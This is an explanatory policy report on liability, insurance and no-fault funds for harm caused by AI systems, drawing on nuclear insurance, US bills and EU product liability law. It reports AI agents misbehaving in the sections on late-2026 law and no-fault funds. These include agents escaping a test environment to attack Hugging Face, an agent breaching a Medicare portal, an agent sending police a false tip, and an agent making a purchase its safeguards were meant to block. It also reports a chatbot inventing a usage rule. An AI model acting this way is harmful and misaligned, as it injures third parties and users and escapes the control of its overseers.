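Reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity do not join the shared layer. Their owners must instead buy insurance worth $185 per kilowatt of heat output, or up to twice that where many people live nearby, to a maximum of $74m. A reactor producing 200,000 kilowatts of heat therefore needs between $37m and $74m of cover. The government pays for further damage up to a total of $560m. A similar formula for AI could make developers of larger or more widely used systems carry more insurance, but it would not by itself reward them for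 making those systems safer.

Under the Act, the government pays all the damages that the Department of Energy's contractors owe to the public, but it can fine the contractors for breaking safety rules. Their employees face criminal penalties if they knowingly and wilfully violate the rules. Like Quebec's premiums based on demerit points, the fines don't depend on an accident.

### Three Mile Island and peer inspection

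In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had reached about $71m, the largest amount ever paid under the Act. The site had $140m of liability insurance, so other operators did not have to contribute.

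The Three Mile Island accident still threatened every operator, because the public and regulators might turn against nuclear power. That year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. Reddy, writing on a personal blog, argues that mutual liability helped the industry to coordinate. It may have helped, but the accident hurt other operators by reducing public trust, not by making them pay damages.

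INPO gained further influence through insurance. After the accident, the NRC became concerned that operators might be unable to afford a clean-up, and it now requires at least $1.06bn of property insurance at each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, sells this insurance. NEIL's members must belong to INPO, so an operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. INPO also grades plants, and NEIL has used the grades in setting premiums. Unlike ratings based on claims, these grades can be used to assess risk even when disasters are rare.

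INPO normally keeps its criticisms within the industry, but Joseph Rees described an exception in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). After a utility's managers failed to act on warnings, INPO took its concerns to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites this case and reports that commentators have found INPO very effective.

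No published study appears to have separated INPO's effect on safety from the effects of liability and regulation. Doing so would be difficult because every large American reactor is under the same liability law, INPO covers the whole industry, and the NRC introduced its own new requirements after Three Mile Island. Serious accidents are also too rare to compare. INPO's history shows that competing companies can build a demanding inspection body, but it is unclear how many accidents INPO has prevented or whether it would have worked without a strong regulator.

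### A nuclear model for AI

In a 2024 paper, Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed a similar system for developers of the most advanced AI models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by criteria such as the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the involvement of critical infrastructure.

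Trout argues that liability for these events should be strict, exclusive and limited. The developer could still object that victims had caused the harm or failed to limit their losses. Making only the developer liable would reduce litigation and make the total risk easier to insure. A cap would keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that raising it much above about $200bn would mostly reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful.

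That last claim is a judgment that Trout does not test. As in the reactor example, a higher cap could increase care by making it worthwhile to reduce the severity of the worst accidents. Less activity could also be a benefit if the remaining risk is large. Trout's stronger argument is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase the money at stake. But a cap would reduce what a developer stands to lose if the developer is worth more than the cap.

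Exclusive liability also has a drawback, because businesses that use an AI system would have less reason to supervise it. Accidents in small planes fell when owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous, or when the developer knows much more about the system than they do. This argument is more convincing for a model that escapes its developer's control than for one that a hospital connects to the wrong equipment.

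Trout gives several reasons to make insurance compulsory. The companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would turn a distant, uncertain cost into one they must pay now. A requirement would also stop safer companies from opting out and leaving insurers with only the riskier ones. Finally, insurers that expected to pay for a catastrophe would have reason to model how one might happen, inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. Trout accepts that some risks are too large to insure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that government take on those risks.

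In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for using insurers as regulators. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the drop in care that being insured normally causes. Trout expects the best results for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, since the market does little to discourage these. He recommends that governments require the few leading developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably through a single mutual they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covers only itself, known as a "pure captive".

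Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed such a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and ill-equipped for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Incident reviews could reveal dangerous flaws before they led to large claims.

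All three authors have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI systems and could benefit from wider demand for AI insurance. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded the company. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout disclosed a research fellowship at AIUC and stated that the paper's research predated the fellowship and received no funding from the company.

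### Sharing losses among a few rivals

A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. Suppose five developers shared the cost of a $5bn accident equally after the first $500m. Each would owe $900m, compared with $47.4m per reactor in the nuclear scheme. The $1m repair that removes a 0.1% chance of the accident would then save the responsible developer an expected $900,000, almost enough to pay for it. The other four would each save as much, so they would have a strong reason to watch their fellow members.

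With so few members, the mutual would struggle to pay for a very large loss. If the cap were $200bn and private insurers again provided only $500m, each of the five members would owe $39.9bn. A catastrophe that turned customers and investors against AI would also reduce the members' income just when they had to pay. The mutual would need to collect much of the money beforehand or demand firm guarantees, as the NRC does.

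AI developers may also be less willing than utilities to let one another inspect their work. For much of INPO's history, American utilities sold power in separate territories, so they seldom lost customers by sharing a safety technique. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector would want to see the unreleased models and research that they most want to keep secret. Independent inspectors working for the mutual could reduce this problem, but the members would own the mutual and might prefer lenient standards. Trout lists the constant threat of government action among the conditions that made self-regulation work in the nuclear industry, and does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

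### Insurers' record as regulators

Insurers have sometimes improved safety. The Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick and spread fire prevention methods, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. American motor insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that such ratings stay honest because insurers pay for the accidents.

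Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In the cases they collect, insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information instead of preventing harm. Competition explains part of this. Rivals can freely use safety research that an insurer funds, and an insurer that makes strict demands may lose customers to a more lenient one.

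Trout replies that a single compulsory insurer would have no rivals to lose customers to. This answers the objections about competition, but such an insurer would have less reason to keep prices low or improve its inspections, which is one reason Trout prefers a mutual. The reply also does not solve the problem of hidden information, since policyholders could still withhold damaging evidence from the insurer.

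Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff made a similar case in 2025 from the history of cyber insurance, the closest existing market to AI insurance. In earlier interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods had found that lawyers often took charge of investigations after a data breach and discouraged technical experts from writing down their conclusions, in case someone used them in court. As a result, insurers learned less about which precautions worked. An AI mutual would face the same danger unless the law kept its incident reviews confidential from victims' lawyers. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that many things must go right before insurance improves AI safety.

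AI incidents can also be harder to observe than car crashes. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a weakness in a company's software and write code to exploit it. The company and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, so the loss would not appear in any data on AI risk. Reddy argues that nuclear risk was easier to model because reactor designs changed slowly and reactors could fail in a limited number of physical ways.

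### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance, according to the law firm Fenwick. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from such policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. By August the exclusions were spreading to cyber and professional liability insurance, according to *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026).

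Some start-ups see an opportunity in this. The head of one, Testudo, told S&P Global that many insurers do not realise they could be exposed to lawsuits over injuries linked to AI, such as suits by families who blame a chatbot for a suicide.

The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so they are weak evidence of whether insurers would cover leading AI developers under a special scheme. Ordinary policies also exclude nuclear accidents, and nuclear operators buy cover from a specialist pool instead. Trout's mutual would similarly cover catastrophes that other policies exclude. But nearly seventy years after the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers still offer only $500m per nuclear site. An AI scheme on the scale Trout has in mind would need to get most of its money from sources other than private insurers.

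AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer that investors thought dangerous would have to pay more interest, giving it a reason to become safer before any accident. Like insurers, investors would need reliable inspections to tell safe developers from dangerous ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that the most extreme risks may need a combination of these bonds, a developers' mutual, special liability rules and government support.

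*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a phased federal backstop for AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. The backstop's effect on safety would depend largely on how high losses had to be before public money became available. Under the nuclear scheme, every operator must pay its full share before Congress considers further relief. If the government began paying for AI accidents once losses reached $1bn, developers would have little financial reason to prevent a $1bn accident from becoming a $50bn one, or to check whether their rivals were working to prevent this.

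## The law on harm done by AI systems in late 2026

No country has enacted a nuclear-style insurance scheme for AI. A person harmed by an AI system usually has to rely on general rules about negligence and defective products, which lawmakers and judges developed for careless people and physical goods. Those rules became harder to apply in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began hacking outside organisations without anyone telling them to. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

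### What an American victim must prove

To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that courts compensate. The victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as a more secure test environment, not just prove that an AI agent did something harmful. Most of the evidence is in the developer's records. Few precedents address how careful AI developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and a business that uses its system, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

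American courts also seldom award negligence damages for purely financial losses. If an AI agent disabled a payment company, a shop that lost a day's sales might recover nothing.

Product liability requires the victim to show a defect, which for an AI system usually means an unreasonable design or warning. Courts first have to decide whether the system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a teenager who had killed himself pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

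Product liability is a poor fit when a developer's agent escapes during testing, because the developer has not supplied it to anyone. The victim would probably have to prove negligence.

Criminal law has a different gap, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not pursue such a case under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks a developer can plead ignorance only the first time, because after several incidents it knows what its agents can do.

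Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that state injury law is flexible enough to cover new situations. But if the developer and the user of an AI agent both took reasonable care, anyone the agent harms may have nobody to sue.

### The administration's preference for liability

The Trump administration has opposed mandatory AI safety rules and argues that liability works better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for "creators" to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agrees.

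The administration has done little to establish that liability. At the White House in September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, but specified no penalty. An earlier executive order directed the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. As the law firm Leake & Andersson noted in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the order did not address liability for harm. That omission matters because most American injury law comes from the states. For existing liability to take the place of safety rules, developers need to know that a court would hold them liable.

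### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. An AI system released before that date stays under the 1985 rules unless someone later modifies it substantially.

The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could help a victim who has no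 access to the developer's training and testing records.

The directive keeps the development-risk defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered, although member states can restrict it. For software, the period in which the danger must have been undiscoverable includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that still updates an AI system may therefore have to keep up with new testing methods after release. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the system needs to stay safe.

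Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property they used only for work, or for data they used even partly for work. Companies and public bodies cannot claim. The directive exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

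In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's carelessness had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, where a product law is weakest. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies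 and lets authorities fine them, so it does not settle who compensates a victim.

### Bills before Congress

American lawmakers have proposed several ways to fill the gaps. The table compares four of them.

| Proposal | What would make a developer liable | Who could act against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | An unreasonable design or warning, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product | Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General |
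| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking, if it knew or should have known its agent could hack | Prosecutors and, through civil liability, victims |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Harm to third parties, even if it took reasonable care | Victims |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Failure to follow a safety plan, report incidents or undergo audits | Regulators |

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. For most claims, the victim would still have to show that the developer acted unreasonably.

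Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after the 2026 hacking incidents. Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but the bill does not require recklessness. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known about its agent's hacking ability, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It could not escape liability by never testing for that ability, so the bill gives developers a reason to test. But the bill covers only hacking, and it gives developers that already have reasonable safeguards no incentive to invent better ones.

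Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by imposing strict liability. It would make it easier for third parties to sue when an AI agent harms them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). They would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, and the developer would gain from any precaution that prevented their losses, including research that a court could never observe.

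Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead shield developers from some claims when licensed professionals use their products.

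The Democrats' victory in the November elections made new liability rules more likely. They will control Congress from January 2027, and Trahan plans to pursue legislation on liability and independent testing, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Any bill is still unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could try to attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year.

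### A Medicare portal and a false police tip

An incident in June 2026 shows how little a developer might have to pay under these rules for a warning sign. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the prime minister described the direct effects as minor.

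In the other incident, an Anthropic research agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip only when it later searched its agents' logs, and it told the police months after the event (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

The table estimates what a developer would owe under each rule if the rule applied where the incident took place.

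| Rule | Breach of the Medicare portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | Perhaps the cost of investigation and repair, if the agency proved carelessness | Almost nothing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Damages and possible criminal penalties, if safeguards were unreasonable | Nothing, since sending a tip is not hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Probably the agency's losses, however careful the developer was | Almost nothing |
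| EU product liability | Nothing, because a public body cannot claim | Nothing |

The false tip could have led police to arrest an innocent person. Damages that cover only the actual loss leave out this kind of risk, so Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston has proposed adding punitive damages to account for it.

None of these liability rules clearly rewards a developer for detecting an incident early. Suppose an unnoticed intrusion would cost its victim $1m, and the victim has a 10% chance of tracing it to the developer. If the developer spent $100,000 reviewing its logs, it would find the intrusion in time to warn the victim and limit the loss to $400,000. The review would save society a net $500,000. But under strict liability, a developer that doesn't review its logs expects to pay $100,000, while one that reviews them and warns the victim pays $500,000, including the cost of the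 review. Reviewing the logs saves the developer money only if the victim has more than a 50% chance of tracing the intrusion without help.

Disclosure deadlines do not fully solve this problem. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the period starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that checks its logs once a year could report an incident many months later and still comply. The law also counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, so these two incidents would probably not qualify on that ground. Australia has agreed to consider deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by AI systems, but had set no rule by November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). To encourage early detection, a law would have to require monitoring or charge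 developers more for harm they should have noticed sooner.

### Strict liability or required safety practices

At the Senate hearing, Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended requiring developers to evaluate systems during development and internal use, and to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce while they work.

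The choice between strict liability and a list of required practices depends partly on who knows which precautions work. Developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and the best safety methods change quickly. Strict liability lets the developer choose its precautions and can reward it for discovering a new one. A list gives the developer a legal reason to do only what is on it. The list may soon be out of date, and a developer may complete a required test without looking seriously for flaws.

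Strict liability works only when victims can trace the harm and collect damages, and a developer might ignore the threat of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Safety requirements can apply before anyone is hurt. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted, takes this approach. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Regulators could seek civil penalties from a developer that did not comply, even if no accident followed.

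Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI. The developer of a free model collects no fees to cover damages, and cannot monitor or withdraw copies that people run on their own computers. Discouraging open models would hurt the researchers and small businesses that benefit from them. But a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw may be more dangerous, and a developer that never has to pay for the harm has little reason to consider that danger before releasing the model.

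Legal safety requirements and strict liability can support each other. Required logs would help victims prove what an agent did, and strict liability would give developers a reason to test for more than the law requires. Much of that benefit would disappear if Congress let developers avoid liability by showing that they had met the requirements. No country has tried either approach on AI for long enough to measure its effect on safety.

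### Passing liability on to customers

Developers often still have a reason to invest in safety even when they can pass the cost of liability to customers through higher fees. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, and its system causes an average of $10m of harm to bystanders each year. If the developer is liable, it might add $10,000 to each customer's annual fee. A repair costing $4m a year would reduce the harm to $2m, so the developer's total cost would fall from $10m to $6m. If its rivals still charge the extra $10,000, the developer can keep the $4m saving or use it to undercut them.

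The developer has less incentive to make the repair if a contract requires customers to pay the claims themselves. The repair would then save each customer $8,000 a year, but the developer would benefit only if customers could tell that the system was safer and paid more for it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would void terms that unreasonably limit liability in contracts between developers and the businesses using their systems.

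Higher fees also discourage customers from using a system whose benefits to them are smaller than the harm it causes. Kahn suggests that AI companies might also move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself and control how people use the system.

Competition over fees can favour unsafe developers when the main danger is a catastrophe. If a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm, a developer that could pay the full amount would need to add $100,000 to each of 1,000 annual fees to cover its expected liability. A developer with only $100m in assets could lose no more than that, so it would need to add only $100. Customers who ignored the danger to bystanders would choose the cheaper developer.

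### A trillion-dollar developer and a bankrupt one

Developers differ widely in how much they could pay. Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $100bn judgment would be about 6% of that value. Anthropic does not hold that much in cash, but it could borrow or sell new shares to pay a large judgment, and if a company fails, victims are paid before shareholders. But a catastrophe would probably drive away customers and investors and reduce the company's value, so victims could not count on recovering its full pre-catastrophe value.

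Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. An American bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. Secured lenders are usually paid first, and injured people share what remains with other creditors. If a bankrupt developer had $20m left for $200m of these remaining claims, a victim owed $5m would receive $500,000, unless insurance covered more. Victims may also be able to sue a wealthier company connected to the product. The mother in the Florida case also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

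Strict liability could give Anthropic a strong financial reason to prevent a $100bn accident while giving a small developer almost none. The small developer's managers might still fear prison. Murphy has said executives could be imprisoned under the AI Agent Accountability Act if their products cause damage.

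## Proposed no-fault funds for AI harm

Liability does little for a victim who cannot prove what went wrong, or whose loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Several researchers have proposed funds that would compensate these people regardless of who was at fault. A fund could compensate victims faster than a lawsuit would, but it would weaken developers' reasons to prevent harm unless careless developers had to pay more into it.

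### The case for a fund

In February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to stop such purchases. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses the case to show how ordinary liability can fail. The reporter had logged the agent in to an online grocery account, so a court might find the reporter partly at fault. In four American states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.

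Few people would sue over $31.43. If the same error cost 10,000 customers that amount each, they would lose $314,300 in total, and the developer might never face a claim.

Larger claims are difficult because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and because several companies may have shaped the system that did the harm. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI systems that advise doctors fit badly into negligence law, which strengthens the existing case for no-fault compensation in medicine. Strict liability would also spare patients from proving fault, but Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects that proposals to impose it on medical AI companies stretch the principles of injury law too far.

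A no-fault fund would still have to decide whether an AI system caused the loss. That is easy when an AI agent's records show that it made the disputed purchase. It is much harder when a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, because a human loan officer might have refused it too. Funds are therefore best suited to harms that are small and easy to see.

### Four designs

Haykel's report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sorts the options into ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for developers that accept safety measures such as outside audits (the carrot), and a no-fault fund (the net).

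Other papers propose funds for narrower purposes. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) calls for governments to compensate people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under official supervision with some rules relaxed. *In support of "no-fault" civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) proposes a fund for harm done by AI systems whose makers were not careless. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes industry "guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank depositors.

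| | Sandbox fund (Tran) | Fund for blameless errors (Marchisio) | Guarantee schemes (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | Net (Haykel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Harm from a sandbox test | Harm without proven negligence, if the developer met scientific standards | Harm that nobody could foresee, or that is too complex to litigate | Verified harm in a listed category |
| How much victims receive | Left open | Standard sums, still to be set | Left open | A schedule for each category |
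| Who pays | The state | Left open | AI companies, according to risk | Developers, at rates still to be set |
| Whether victims may sue | Yes, under strict liability | Yes, if the developer was negligent or broke the standards | Not after accepting an award | Possibly, for serious harm |
| What keeps developers careful | Remaining liability and lessons from claims | Negligence liability and rules on managing risk | Higher contributions for riskier companies | Lawsuits, or recovery by the fund |

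Erdélyi and Erdélyi also describe a more detailed plan by a legal scholar, Pearl, for crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each vehicle into a fund that would compensate deaths and injuries in full. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but members would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. A plain sales tax would not reward a manufacturer for having fewer crashes, so the effect on safety would depend mainly on those programmes.

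### Errors that nobody could foresee

Marchisio argues that a learning system can make mistakes even if its developer designed and built it correctly. If no further spending could have prevented a mistake, making the developer pay for it prevents nothing and may keep useful products off the market. Marchisio even rejects compulsory insurance for these errors, because insurers would pass the cost of claims back to developers through premiums.

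This is a good argument about unavoidable harm. But a developer that cannot predict a particular mistake can still make mistakes rarer, for example by testing more or by limiting what the system is allowed to do. It would gain from doing so under strict liability, but Marchisio's fund would give it no reward for exceeding the standard, much as a doctor gains nothing from taking more than customary care. Marchisio accepts that no-fault schemes weaken the incentive to be careful, and would add rules on how organisations manage risk. The article leaves open what those rules would be and who would write the standards.

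The guarantee schemes have a similar difficulty. Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite an experiment to show that AI errors can be unforeseeable. Researchers trained a system on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The system learned to identify wolves by the snow, so it mistook huskies in snow for wolves. A developer might not have predicted that error, but could have found it by testing a few pictures of huskies in snow. If the fund paid for every unforeseen error, a developer that skipped its tests could pass the cost of the resulting harm to the rest of the industry. To prevent this, the fund would have to determine what reasonable testing would have revealed, which is close to the negligence inquiry it was meant to avoid.

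Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also relax negligence law. They would add the social value of AI, U, to the cost of precautions, B, in Learned Hand's formula, so that a developer is negligent only if the expected harm exceeds B + U. Courts would normally find a developer negligent for not spending $2m to prevent $6m of expected harm. If they also counted $5m for the system's value to society, B + U would be $7m and the developer could skip the precaution without being negligent. But the system's value is a reason to skip a precaution only if the precaution would destroy some of that value, and a court can already count that loss as part of B.

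### Public money for sandbox tests

People harmed in sandbox tests have a special claim on the state. Showing that a company broke a safety rule helps victims in a negligence case, but a sandbox may have suspended that rule. Regulators also design and supervise the tests, so Tran argues that the state shares responsibility for the risk. Existing sandbox laws seldom recognize that responsibility. The EU's AI Act makes companies liable to third parties for damage during a test and does not mention state liability, while Utah's law expressly excludes it.

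In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) argues that compensation and deterrence are separate aims, so a government can pay victims while strict liability continues to deter companies. This works only if the company still has to pay something after the state has compensated the victim. Tran also describes the no-fault fund as a form of innovation subsidy that would relieve small companies of the cost of unforeseen harm. To that extent, the fund would reduce their incentive to avoid such harm. The problem is smaller in a regulatory sandbox, where the regulator can watch the test and stop it. Tran leaves open whether the fund should replace lawsuits and how governments and industry should divide the cost.

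Tran bases the proposal on the vaccine injury programme. Governments can create such schemes quickly. The number of countries with one rose from 28 in December 2019 to more than 130 within about two years. Congress set up the American programme after manufacturers had stopped selling vaccines, whereas Tran and Marchisio both acknowledge that liability has not yet visibly slowed AI. Their argument about innovation is therefore a prediction.

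Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more cautious about public money because private companies do most AI development for profit, and a state-backed fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies keep the gains. Tran now finds the case for public funding strongest where governments are closely involved in the risky activity, as they are in sandboxes.

### Writing an injury table for AI

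An injury table for AI would be harder to write than the vaccine table, which lists recognisable injuries with short time limits, because officials can list only harms already observed, and developers may replace the model responsible within months. Officials still had not finished a table for COVID-19 vaccines more than five years after the first doses.

Entries that describe a type of loss would last longer than those that describe a technical fault. For example, "a payment the customer did not authorise" would still make sense after the developer had replaced the model. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot fund to cover unauthorised payments by financial agents above a minimum amount. A minimum would reduce administrative costs, but it could exclude losses such as the $31.43, which make the least sense to take to court.

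Business disruption, Haykel's other example of a category, would cause more disputes. In April 2025 a customer service chatbot at Cursor, a coding tool company, told customers that they could use only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such rule, and many customers cancelled. A fund would have to decide whether Cursor was a victim or the party at fault, and how many customers left because of the chatbot rather than an unrelated bug that kept logging them out.

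Some harms also develop too slowly for a short time limit on claims. Tran gives the example of bias in automated decisions, and notes that the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, generally allows ten years for property claims. Later amendments allow thirty years for personal injury.

One solution is to use the schedule only to set amounts, such as a fixed sum for a death, and let experts decide what caused each loss. The fund could then cover new kinds of failure, but it would lose the speed that comes from presuming causation. Another solution is to let victims sue over any harm that the schedule does not list. This would also be better for safety, because if the fund were the only remedy for unlisted harms too, developers would have no liability for dangers that nobody had yet discovered.

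### Making careless developers pay

A flat levy can drive careful developers out of a voluntary fund. Suppose four developers cause an average of $1m, $2m, $3m and $10m of harm a year, and each pays the fund $4m a year. If developers outside the fund are strictly liable, the first three would save money by leaving. The fourth would then have to cover its own $10m. Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour compulsory membership, which would keep all four in the fund but would not by itself give any of them a reason to reduce harm.

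The fund could instead pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer. Haykel models this on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims of American oil spills when the responsible company cannot or will not pay, and then seeks repayment from the company.

Letting a fund recover its payouts from developers could give them more reason to prevent small harms than they have now. Suppose $500,000 of testing would stop a payment agent from making 10,000 wrongful payments of $300 each, or $3m in total. If only 2% of the victims would sue and win, testing would save the developer just $60,000 in damages, so it would not test. If a fund paid all the victims and had more than a one-in-six chance of recovering the $3m from the developer, testing would be worth its cost.

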